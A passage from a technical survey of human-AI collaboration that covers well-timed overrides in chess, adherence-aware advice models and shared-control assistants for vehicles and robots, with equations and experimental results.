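| When acting now looked at least as good as waiting | 0.705 |

The last rule approximately solves the stopping problem in the previous section. Under this rule, the gain from acting is the difference in expected final score when the weak engines play on, and the gain from waiting is predicted by a model trained on 100,000 games. The helper played strong-engine moves throughout, so the whole improvement from 0.512 to 0.705 came from timing. A second well-timed move raised the score to 0.822.

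This is far more than the 2 points that Valuemax gained over Stockfish at random positions. The two results are not strictly comparable, because people are worse than a 1500-rated engine at winning good positions. The paper suggests subtracting about 0.08 to allow for this, which leaves a score of about 0.63 with one well-timed override. Even so, an assistant with a single override would probably gain more by choosing the right moment than by playing Valuemax's move instead of Stockfish's. Nobody has yet tested Valuemax with well-timed overrides on people.

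### Engines built to partner weaker players

Hamade and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which control can pass to the weaker player at any time. In their tag-team chess, each side consists of a strong engine and the weakest Maia, which do not communicate, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. They also used a version of "hand and brain" chess, in which the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move for a piece of that type.

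They built three kinds of strong partner. Tree searches ahead using only Maia's move predictions and values. Expector considers the four possible outcomes of the next two coin tosses, predicts the other players' moves, and picks the move with the best average result according to a strong engine. It therefore accounts for a weak partner over two half-moves and assumes strong play after that. Attuned is a version of Leela trained further on tag-team or hand-and-brain games, so it learns the value of the combined policy.

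The opposing side paired ordinary Leela with the same Maia. All three partners beat that team in both games, with the highest scores being 66.5% for Expector in tag-team chess and about 60% for Tree in hand and brain. Yet all three were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess, where Expector scored 14% against it and Tree 0.5%. Their weakness does not explain their success as partners, because Maia itself did badly in the strong partner's role.

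In the tag-team games, Expector's own moves lost slightly more winning probability than Leela's, an average of 1.37 percentage points against 1.16. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. Part of that gap came from Expector helping its partner, and part from it creating positions that were harder for the opposing Maia. In hand and brain, Tree's choices did not improve its partner's moves, so its success must have come from the opponents' mistakes. An assistant whose user faces a strong opponent, or none, could not count on such mistakes and would have to rely on helping the user.

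The partners' results also depended on how well they modeled the weaker player. Hamade and colleagues paired Expector with models of 23 individual players rated between 1400 and 1900, but Expector still predicted their moves with the nearest general-purpose Maia. Its median score fell to 53.3%, although it still won significantly more than half of the points with 18 of the 23. Partners trained for Maia lost when the weak player was an equally strong version of Stockfish, so they had evidently adapted to the kinds of mistakes Maia makes as well as to how often it makes them.

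No people took part in these experiments. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had people play hand and brain with a Maia teammate, but it studied when they switched roles, not whether a specially adapted partner helps.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) tested the assumption about future play more directly. Its team consisted of a Maia rated 1900 and a version of Leela of similar strength, and a manager chose between their moves whenever they disagreed. One manager was a strong Stockfish, which valued each move as if Stockfish would play the rest of the game. Another learned from the team's own results, through policy iteration on the combined policy. After each disagreement, the researchers played out both moves under the current manager and trained the next manager on the outcomes.

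| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with Stockfish as manager, best setting | 0.501 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.544 |

Playing alone, the strongest version of Stockfish used as manager would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent. Its knowledge of chess helped much less when weaker players chose the moves, and a manager that saw only the position, not the two candidate moves, did better. That manager lost its advantage when Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions. Stockfish was the better manager at first, but with the most unequal teams neither manager beat Leela playing alone.

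Researchers have since applied random handovers to language models. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a strong model and a weaker one take turns writing a solution, and only the strong model learns from the result. The strong model soon uses less jargon and remains more accurate than its partner. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which randomly chooses the model that writes each word, cautions that success in this task does not prove that the weaker model understands the stronger one's reasoning.

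## Advice that the person may ignore

Most assistants can only recommend an action, and the person decides whether to take it. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2026) cites this result and a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. According to *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026), which reports on a psychology study, people use good advice less than they could.

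People are sometimes right to ignore advice. In the same field experiment, overriding the advice raised profits on products with growing sales and lowered them on products in decline. Sun and colleagues (2022) found that workers in Alibaba's warehouses could fit some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software didn't account for items that fold or compress. When the researchers changed the recommendations for orders that workers would probably overrule, non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask how to make such adjustments systematically in tasks with many turns.

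### The adherence-aware model

In their model, the person follows each piece of advice with probability $\theta$, the adherence level, and otherwise acts out of habit. If $\pi^A$ is the assistant's advice policy, the combined policy is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \theta\,\pi^A(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\,\pi^H(a \mid s).$$

This has the same form as the combined policy for overrides, but the assistant no longer controls how often its action takes effect. Let $V_\theta(s)$ be the best expected return that any advice can achieve from $s$. It satisfies

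$$V_\theta(s) = \theta \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s')\right]\Big] + (1-\theta)\sum_a \pi^H(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_\theta(s')\right]\Big].$$

With $\theta = 1$ this is the Bellman optimality equation, and with $\theta = 0$ it is the expectation equation for the person's policy. So $V_1 = V^*$ and $V_0 = V^H$.

The assistant's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process in which "action $a$" means recommending $a$. Its rewards and transitions mix the effects of the advice with those of the person's habits:

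$$\begin{aligned}
R_\theta(s,a) &= \theta R(s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_b \pi^H(b \mid s)\,R(s,b) \\
P_\theta(s' \mid s,a) &= \theta P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_b \pi^H(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b)
\end{aligned}$$

Once the assistant knows $\theta$ and $\pi^H$, it can therefore find the best advice with any standard method for computing an optimal policy. The person's habits become part of the environment, just as an opponent's replies do in chess.

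The equation has a single solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The maximum and the average over fixed habits are both non-expansions, so a fixed mixture of the two is as well, and discounting makes the update a contraction. Multiple solutions can arise for a Boltzmann-rational person, but not here, because the weights don't depend on the values.

When the person ignores the advice, they act the same way whatever it was, so the best advice maximises $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s')]$. As $\theta$ approaches 0, this quantity approaches $Q^H(s,a)$, so an assistant that people rarely listen to should recommend roughly the action it would choose if it could override the person once. The person's own policy is not always an optimal recommendation at low adherence, although Grand-Clément and Pauphilet remark that it is. For example, a person who would toss a coin at $s_2$ in the two-turn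 example gains from the advice to go right at any $\theta$ above 0.

### Half-followed advice in the two-turn example

Suppose the assistant recommends optimal play, which is to go right twice. At $s_2$, the person follows the advice with probability $\theta$ and otherwise tosses a coin, so the state is worth $\theta \times 1 + (1-\theta) \times 0 = \theta$. At $s_0$, the person goes right with probability $\theta$ and otherwise goes left for 0.5. The expected return is

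$$\theta \times \theta + (1-\theta) \times 0.5 = \frac{1-\theta}{2} + \theta^2.$$

Dieckow and Murena, who write $\alpha$ for the probability of acceptance, give this formula. The return is below the unaided 0.5 whenever $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, and lowest at $\theta = 0.25$:

| Adherence level | Advice from optimal play | Best advice | Best advice at $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Makes no difference |
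| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right |

The harm comes from people who take the first piece of advice and ignore the second. Few people do this when adherence is very low, because few take the first piece, or when it is high, because most take both. The threshold of 0.5 agrees with the earlier finding that going right is better if the person chooses correctly at $s_2$ more than 75% of the time. With advice, the person chooses correctly there with probability $(1+\theta)/2$, which exceeds 0.75 when $\theta$ exceeds 0.5.

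### How much adherence matters

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task where advice from the optimal policy is worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount. In their example, the recommended route yields slightly more reward than the usual one but passes through a state that the person handles badly. They compare this route to a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, the unaided return is 0.5, and perfect adherence would raise it to only 0.55. If the person follows just under half of the advice, the return falls to about 0.27, and the advice helps only when adherence is above 95%. A mistake in that state reduces the reward on every later turn, so the possible loss grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

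Advice that takes adherence into account never does worse than no advice, because the assistant can always recommend what the person would do anyway. Its value also never falls as adherence rises. If adherence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, the assistant can still get the old result by giving its old advice half the time and recommending the person's usual behaviour the other half. Advice that ignores adherence can lower the person's return as adherence rises. In the two-turn example, someone who follows 25% of optimal-play advice gets a lower return than someone who follows none.

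The best advice changes in jumps as the adherence level $\theta$ varies. There are finitely many ways to assign one recommendation to each state, and the return from each varies smoothly with $\theta$, so the best assignment changes only where two assignments have equal returns. Above some adherence level below 1, the best advice is to play optimally. When actions do not affect later states, as in the quiz with a fixed list of questions, the best advice does not depend on adherence.

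To see how large the losses might be in less contrived problems, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated them for two small models. In one, a manager decides each turn whether to repair a machine that wears out in stages. In the other, a patient moves between five levels of health and may die, and higher doses of a drug improve the odds but have a lower immediate reward because they are more invasive. Optimal play gives a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. The table compares optimal-play advice with the best advice at the same adherence level:

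| Task | Person's habit | Largest loss from optimal-play advice | Optimal play is the best advice when $\theta$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs | 13.34% | 0.88 |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 6.52% | 0.82 |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.97% | 0.51 |
| Patient | Always a high dose | Close to 0% | 0.20 |

For a manager who repairs the machine only after it breaks down, the largest loss was 4.01%, and the loss was at most about 0.5% when $\theta$ was 0.35 or more. The person's habits therefore matter as much as the adherence level. These losses are relative to better advice, so they don't show that optimal-play advice was worse than no advice. Both models are also simplified, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet chose the habits in them rather than measuring them.

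### Different ways of ignoring advice

The model assumes that a person decides independently each turn whether to follow advice, but people may instead decide once whether to trust the assistant. If someone in the two-turn example follows all of the advice with probability $\theta$ and none of it otherwise, optimal-play advice returns $0.5 + 0.5\theta$, which is never below 0.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list the relation between this kind of person and their model as unknown. The example shows that the two can differ. At $\theta = 0.5$, the return is 0.75 for a person who decides once and 0.5 for one who decides each turn. An assistant therefore needs to know whether people abandon its advice partway through, and it can't learn this from an average adherence rate.

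If the assistant knows only that adherence lies in some range, it can plan for the lowest value. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this gives the best guaranteed return, even if adherence varies from turn to turn in the most harmful way. But it can give a lower return than another plan would if adherence is higher. An assistant that knows only that $\theta$ is at least 0.4 would recommend left at $s_0$ and secure a return of 0.5. If $\theta$ were 0.9, going right would have returned 0.86.

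Adherence can also depend on the state and the advice, since people may accept a small change to their habits more readily than a large one. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows for this and lets the assistant say nothing. In its model, a person who rejects advice always does something other than what the assistant recommended. If adherence at $s_2$ is 0.3, advice to go right therefore lowers the chance of going right from 50% to 30%, so silence is better. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person who ignores the advice may still go right out of habit, so the same advice raises the chance to 65%.

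In the simpler model, higher adherence never lowers the best achievable return. Chen and colleagues state that the same holds in theirs, but it can fail if advice makes the recommended action less likely. For example, an assistant could steer someone who always does the opposite of its advice at $s_2$ by recommending left, but could no longer do so if the person began to follow its advice half the time.

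People can also follow advice too readily. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model decision makers whose preferences depend on the recommendation itself, which makes them respond too strongly to it. They show that an algorithm can improve the final decisions by strategically withholding some recommendations. Chen and colleagues limit advice because constant advice is annoying. They subtract a penalty from the reward each time the assistant gives advice, much like the penalty for each override discussed earlier. Raising the penalty shows which states need advice most, because the assistant stops advising in the other states first.

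### Learning whether the person listens

An assistant usually has to learn a person's adherence level while it is helping. Chen and colleagues' first algorithm is given the task and the person's habits but not the adherence level. It starts with the estimate that the person follows all advice, computes the best advice under that estimate, and lowers the estimate as evidence accumulates. The estimate stays at the top of the plausible range, so the algorithm keeps trying advice that would be valuable if the person followed it.

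For a task with $H$ turns, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the advice falls more than $\epsilon$ short of the best in at most on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ runs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound for a comparable general-purpose algorithm is $H$ times as large. A second algorithm starts with no knowledge of the task or of the person's habits and adherence level, and finds near-optimal advice for every penalty on giving advice at once. It needs on the order of $H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ runs, which would be too many to ask of a person in most real tasks.

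An assistant that starts by assuming full adherence will first give optimal-play advice, which may do harm until its estimate of adherence falls. Starting from the lowest plausible value avoids this harm but may prevent learning. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when the advice matches the person's habit, nobody can tell whether the person followed it. In the two-turn example, a cautious assistant recommends left at $s_0$, where the person always goes left, so it would never discover that the person was willing to follow better advice.

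Dieckow and Murena's assistant learns both a person's adherence and their habits, without any earlier records of that person. It keeps a probability distribution over possible people, each defined by an acceptance rule and a policy. On each turn it samples several of them and works out the best advice for each. It then picks one of these suggestions at random, weighting each by the number of sampled people it is best for. After the real person chooses, it updates the distribution according to how well each possible person's rule and policy predicted that choice.

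Suppose the assistant thinks adherence is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, knows about the coin toss at $s_2$ and recommends right there. The person goes right with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The probability that adherence is 0.8 therefore changes from 50% to 60% if the person goes right, or to 20% if they go left. Going left is more informative here because a person who goes right might have done so by chance.

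Dieckow and Murena tested the method on simulated people crossing a grid. Reaching the target added 1 to the return and each step subtracted 0.01, but landmarks attracted or repelled the people. When the assistant knew the person's policy and adherence, adjusted advice had higher and less variable returns than optimal-play advice across 20 random sets of preferences, especially at low adherence. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated adherence, which supports planning for low adherence.

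When the assistant had to learn about the person, it did clearly better than optimal-play advice at adherence levels up to 0.3, in a grid designed to have strongly repellent areas. It did as well there as an assistant that knew the person from the start. When the person moved at random, which the assistant's model did not account for, it did about as well as optimal-play advice. In the last test, the person accepted advice less often as the walk went on, and the assistant could stay silent. It learned to save its suggestions for critical states. The tests involved no real people. The method may also have to solve a new planning problem on every turn.

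### Tips in a virtual kitchen

*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested advice on real people, and its results seem to favour optimal values. Players managed a virtual kitchen in which a chef, a sous-chef and a server had to make four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. Cooking a burger took the chef 4 steps and the server 12, while plating it took the chef 6 and the server 1. Players often had to choose between giving a worker a job they were slow at and leaving them idle.

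A tip was a simple rule that players could apply throughout a round. Bastani and colleagues wanted to find the tip that would most increase a player's total reward if the player followed it and otherwise played as usual. Measuring this directly would have required data on people using each tip, so they instead took records of unaided players, replaced actions according to the tip, and added up the resulting $Q^*$ values. This approximation assumes that the tip barely changes which states people visit. In the two-turn example, it would estimate a gain of 0.5 from going right at $s_0$, when the true gain is −0.5.

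One group of players had three rounds with a full kitchen. Another had two such rounds and then four without the chef. The experiment compared the $Q^*$ tip with no tip, with the tip that earlier players most often chose for others, and with a tip based on how often optimal play used each action:

| Kitchen | Tip from $Q^*$ | Tip from earlier players | Tip from frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Chef should never plate | Strategically leave some workers idle | Chef should chop once |
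| Without the chef | Server should cook twice | Server should cook once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

The $Q^*$ tip beat all three alternatives both in the full kitchen (1,317 players) and in the kitchen without the chef (1,011 players). In the full kitchen, where the optimum is 20 steps, players with this tip averaged 22.5 steps in the final round, and 35% reached the optimum, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. Without the chef, where the optimum is 34 steps, players with the tip averaged 37.1, and 19% reached the optimum, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

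These results are consistent with Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's proof that optimal-play advice can do great harm in some tasks. In the two-turn example, following half of the advice can be worse than following none, but this is less of a risk in the kitchen game. A player who follows only half of the advice to have the server cook twice has the server cook once. That was the earlier players' tip, and players who received it did better than those with no tip. Bastani and colleagues also found that visited states did not shift much, so their approximation was probably reasonable for this game.

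The players also learned, whereas the adherence-aware model assumes fixed habits. Adherence to the $Q^*$ tip more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef. In Bastani and colleagues' survey, some players said they had ignored the tip at first because the server was slow at cooking, then tried it and did better. Players with this tip also discovered other parts of the optimal strategy, including having the sous-chef plate twice, which was the frequency tip. The tip changed $\pi^H$ itself, so the value of the original policy would have underestimated the tip's benefit.

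The frequency tip shows that this danger also applies to people. The tip was part of optimal play in both kitchens, but in the kitchen without the chef, players who received it did worse than players with no tip. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to players' difficulty fitting the advice into the rest of their work. Plating comes late in the process, and the tip did not address the bottleneck, which was cooking.

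In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues tried to increase adherence to the $Q^*$ tip in the first two rounds without the chef. Paying players to follow it raised adherence in the final round by 18% compared with the tip alone, but saved only 0.4 steps. Telling players that high performers had followed it raised adherence by 8%, and combining this with payment raised it by 13%, but neither approach clearly improved performance. They conclude that greater adherence may not help people who don't know how to use a tip.

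The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the experiment could easily have missed the savings expected from the other two methods. The algorithm predicted that the tip would save 2.32 steps. If the increases are in percentage points, the payments led 18 more players in every hundred to follow the tip, which should save about 0.4 steps on average, and the measured saving matched that. The other two methods should save only about 0.2 and 0.3 steps, and the measured differences have standard errors of roughly 0.2.

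## Shared control of vehicles and robots

In shared control, a person and an assistant both send commands to the same machine many times a second. The person might hold a joystick or steering wheel while the assistant adjusts or replaces each command. $Q^H(s,a)$, the right value for a single override, fits shared control badly because at 50 commands a second the assistant can act again 20 milliseconds later. A single corrected command also achieves little, since a person who is steering towards a wall will undo it with the next command. The assistant needs the value of the combined policy. Existing systems compute values under different assumptions about whose policy will be followed afterwards, and some of these assumptions are false.

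### The closest acceptable action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine built an early and influential system in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant could observe the craft's position and speed but not the flags, so the player's key presses were its only information about where to land.

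The assistant treats the person's current input $a^h$ as part of the state. It learns the value of each action by Q-learning, with the target

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a^{h\prime}, a'),$$

where $a^{h\prime}$ is the input the person actually gives next. The maximum covers only the assistant's next action. The learned values therefore assume that the person keeps giving input in their usual way and that the assistant always carries out the action it rates highest.

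In practice the assistant is more restrained, because people steer badly if they cannot see the effects of their own commands. An action is acceptable if

$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \ge (1-\alpha)\left(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}\right),$$

where $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest action values in the current state. The assistant carries out the acceptable action most similar to the person's. At $\alpha = 0$ it always takes the best action, and at $\alpha = 1$ the person has full control. In between, the values describe a more forceful assistant than the one the person gets, so they can overestimate the return from states that need further correction.

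Straitouri and colleagues' wildfire game used the same test to decide which actions to allow. The test compares how far each action falls below the best one with the gap between the best and worst actions. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 8 and 0, and $\alpha = 0.3$. The cut-off is 7, so the second action is acceptable. If the worst action were worth 7 instead of 0, the cut-off would be 9.1 and the assistant would reject the second action, although it would still be only 2 below the best.

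In experiments with simulated players, an assistant's success sometimes depended heavily on which player it had trained with. One simulated player fired the side thrusters towards the landing site and ignored gravity. An assistant trained with this player landed successfully in 46% of their games together, compared with at most 10% for assistants trained with other players or with none. The choice of training partner made little difference for a player whose only flaw was being slow to change actions.

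Twelve people then played 30 games with the assistant and 30 without, at $\alpha = 0.6$. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with help. Player and assistant together also succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but crashed more often. Some players found the assistant inconsistent and thought it slowed the descent too much to keep the craft stable.

In a second study, four people flew a real drone to a landing pad and had to finish with its camera facing a chosen object. Reddy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the tolerance rule became a switch. Success rates rose again, but the researchers call the evidence mainly anecdotal because only four people took part.

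In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) removed the mismatch between the values and the assistant's behaviour. One version of their method subtracts a penalty whenever the assistant changes the person's action. Another includes the number of remaining overrides in the state, as in the recursion for $W_k(s)$. The values then describe the same person continuing to act, with the assistant stepping in only when the benefit outweighs the penalty or the loss of one remaining override. In tests with only simulated players, the penalty version beat the tolerance rule in almost every comparison of score against frequency of overrides. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best score the researchers had reached while overriding 21% of actions.

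### Taking over by an expert's values

Other systems take their values from an expert program and do not try to predict what the person will do. Their rule for taking control comes from *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), in which a teacher program guards a student program that is learning to drive. Some earlier teachers took control whenever the student chose an action that they would be unlikely to choose. If the student were stuck behind a slow car, a cautious teacher of this kind would block every attempt to overtake.

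Xue and colleagues compare expected returns instead. If $\pi^S$ is the student's policy and $V^T$ and $Q^T$ are the teacher's own values, the teacher takes control when

$$V^T(s) - \sum_a \pi^S(a \mid s)\, Q^T(s,a) > \varepsilon.$$

Both terms assume that the teacher drives from the next step on. The student may overtake if the teacher would do about as well continuing from there as by staying behind.

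$Q^T$ assumes that the teacher takes every later action, which is false whenever the student keeps control, but the performance difference lemma still bounds the loss from the rule. The teacher's own steps have an average advantage of zero under $Q^T$, and the steps it allows the student lose at most $\varepsilon$ each on average, so the combined policy's expected return is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the teacher's. The bound for the rule based on similar actions grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, these factors are 100 and 10,000. The guarantee depends on the teacher checking every later step, so it would not apply after a handover to the student.

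In a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 test scenes, students, which were all programs, reached similar performance with strong, medium and weak teachers, and outperformed the weaker teachers. The teacher's value estimates were unreliable in unfamiliar states, so the teacher also took over when several copies of its value network disagreed.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rule to people whose goals the assistant does not know. IDA stands for interventional diffusion assistance. The researchers first train an expert that can see the goal and learn its action values for each possible goal. They then train the assistant on records of the expert's behavior with the goals removed. The assistant, a diffusion model, adds noise to the person's action and then removes it so that the action moves closer to what an expert might do. The new action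 replaces the person's only if the expert's values rank it higher for every possible goal. These values assume that an expert who knows the goal will act from then on.

Eight people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, for 90 games under each form of control:

| Form of control | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
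| Assistant adjusts every action | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Assistant takes over selectively | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Constant adjustment prevented most crashes but often kept players from landing where they wanted. Selective takeover led to slightly more crashes but far more successful landings, and players felt more in control.

McMahan and colleagues prove that selective takeover does no worse than the person if the person is nearly optimal, and no worse than the assistant if the person is nearly as bad as possible. They prove nothing for people in between, and a variant of the two-turn example shows that takeover can do harm. Suppose the better direction at $s_2$ depends on a goal that only the person knows, but the person still chooses by coin toss there. An expert would go right at $s_0$ for either goal and get 1, so the assistant overrides the person's move left. At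 $s_2$ neither action is better for both goals, so the assistant doesn't intervene. The person then gets 0 on average, instead of the 0.5 they would have got alone. This risk is smaller in Lunar Lander, because keeping the craft upright helps with every goal and the assistant can keep doing so until landing.

### Training with synthetic people

*Dreaming to Assist* (DeCastro, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for a simulated race car that adds its own steering and acceleration to the driver's. The assistant infers what the driver is trying to do, such as overtaking an opponent or staying behind. Its reward combines progress, safety, a penalty for large corrections, and a score from a model of an optimal driver with the inferred intention. That model scores only the current moment. The assistant learns to estimate future return by driving alongside partly trained synthetic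 drivers, so the estimate assumes that an imperfect driver and the assistant continue together.

The test used five weak synthetic drivers for each intention. On a 960-metre section with sharp bends, the assistant increased average progress by 72 for drivers trying to overtake (standard deviation 44) and by 61 for those trying to stay behind. A similar assistant that did not infer intentions reduced progress in both cases. The drivers who wanted to overtake got further along the track but scored no better on their own objective. DeCastro and colleagues had not yet tested the assistant with real drivers.

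Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also trained with a simulated person, then tested the result on 12 real ones. Their assistant sends a weighted average of the person's command and an expert's, and chooses the weight afresh at every step from the situation and the probability of each goal. Its value function therefore describes the combined policy, with the simulated person in the person's place. Participants steered a cursor around obstacles to a target:

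| Form of help | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Level of help set by the person | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Method of Reddy and colleagues | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| Method of McMahan and colleagues | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| Method of Farhadi and colleagues | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

The expert's weight averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the target became clear. The ranking gives some support to values based on the combined policy, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the methods also differ in how they infer goals and in whether they blend commands or switch between them.

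### Safety filters

A safety filter lets the person act freely unless a command would make a later accident unavoidable. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, tested two such filters in a realistic racing simulator. Both use a value function that measures the smallest safety margin the car will ever have:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

Here $g(s)$ is the current distance to the edge of the track or the nearest car, whichever is smaller, and $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The equation takes the minimum over time instead of adding up rewards as the Bellman equations do, because a single crash is a failure however well the rest of the drive goes. Since the equation also takes the maximum over actions, $V(s)$ is the value under a perfect controller from now on. If $V(s)$ is positive, some sequence of commands keeps the car safe, but the driver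 might not find it.

A last-resort filter leaves the driver alone until $V$ reaches zero and then hands control to a fallback program. The alternative from Oh and colleagues picks the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$V(s') \ge \kappa V(s),$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. This limits how quickly the safety margin can shrink, so the filter intervenes earlier and more gently.

In the study, 83 participants drove for ten minutes with one of the two filters or with no help. The gentler filter changed drivers' commands more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%), but its average change was smaller (0.184 against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1). Drivers with the gentler filter had significantly fewer failures than those without help and felt about as much in control. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety,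 but drivers with the gentler one felt more in control.

Oh and colleagues avoid modelling the driver, because a filter that relies on one person's policy may fail with people of other skill levels or intentions. The drawback is that the filter reacts only to immediate danger and does not prepare drivers for what comes next.

With robot arms, the average of two safe commands can also be unsafe. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the assistant steers right, the average command moves the arm straight into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a constraint of the same family after blending the commands. In a virtual-reality study, participants reported more trust and less interference with this system than when they controlled the arm alone.

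A filter can also work without the perfect controller. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) filters a language model's output using the expected safety of the unfiltered model's continuation, and proves that this never lowers expected safety.

### How early the assistant steps in

When a shared-control system should intervene depends on how it assumes the car will be driven afterwards. For example, a car travelling towards an obstacle at 30 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if a perfect controller reacts at once and brakes at 9 m/s². It needs 120 metres if a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s².

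A last-resort filter waits until the car is 50 metres from an obstacle and then brakes as hard as it can. With 30 commands a second, the car covers one metre per step, and the perfect controller's margin is the distance to the obstacle minus 50 metres. If $\kappa = 0.98$, the margin may shrink by at most 2% per step, so the gentler filter starts to slow the car when the margin is 50 metres, or 100 metres from the obstacle. An assistant that can only warn the driver has to do so by 120 metres, over two seconds before the last-resort filter would brake. It would need to warn a driver who reacts more slowly even earlier, but a fixed $\kappa$ gives a novice and a professional the same margin.

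| Assumed later behaviour | Used by | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect controller | Oh and colleagues | As late as possible, unless the designer adds a margin |
| Expert or teacher | Xue and colleagues, McMahan and colleagues | Late, because an expert could still recover from most mistakes |
| The person, with an assistant that always takes its best action | Reddy and colleagues | Often late, because the values count on more help than the person will get |
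| The person and the assistant as they will really act | Tan and colleagues, DeCastro and colleagues, Farhadi and colleagues | Earlier where the modelled person tends to get into trouble and later help would be costly or insufficient |

Late intervention is safe as long as the assistant stays on and can act fast enough. In the cliff example, a filter that checked every step could let the walker follow the edge, because it would block any random step off the cliff. If the filter might switch off, the relevant value is that of the walker's own policy without the filter, and the assistant should guide the walker away from the edge well before the filter switches off.

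### Weak assistants and drivers who learn

Some recent assistants perform much worse alone than the people they help. In *SAPS* (2026), people shared control of a robot with a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The model alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts, and 13 operators using remote control succeeded in 34.5%. When the operators could take over from the model, the success rate rose to 77.4%, with a person in control about 44% of the time. A value function for either partner acting alone would have predicted a lower return.

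*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a robot that steers instruments through a model of blood vessels. The AI policy performed poorly alone, but when clinicians chose which sections it would handle, the success rate was slightly higher than under direct control. The clinicians decided when to hand over control and when to take it back, so the timing did not depend on the assistant's value estimates.

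Help can also improve the person's own policy, as the kitchen tips did. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes an assistant that guides drivers towards situations they are likely to learn from. In two simulated driving tasks with 60 people, drivers' unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with ordinary blended control, and they had 50% fewer collisions than people who practised alone.

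## Inferring what people want from imperfect actions

Every calculation so far has assumed that the assistant knows the reward. Chess has an agreed reward, and the designers of a kitchen game can choose theirs. In most of life, no reward is written down, and an assistant that doesn't know the reward cannot compute $V^H$, even if it can predict everything the person will do. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from the person's actions. This is difficult because the same action may be a step towards a goal, which the assistant should support, or a mistake, which it should correct.

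### A condition that fallible people violate

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that would make an observed policy optimal. The proof, which Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, starts from the requirement

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

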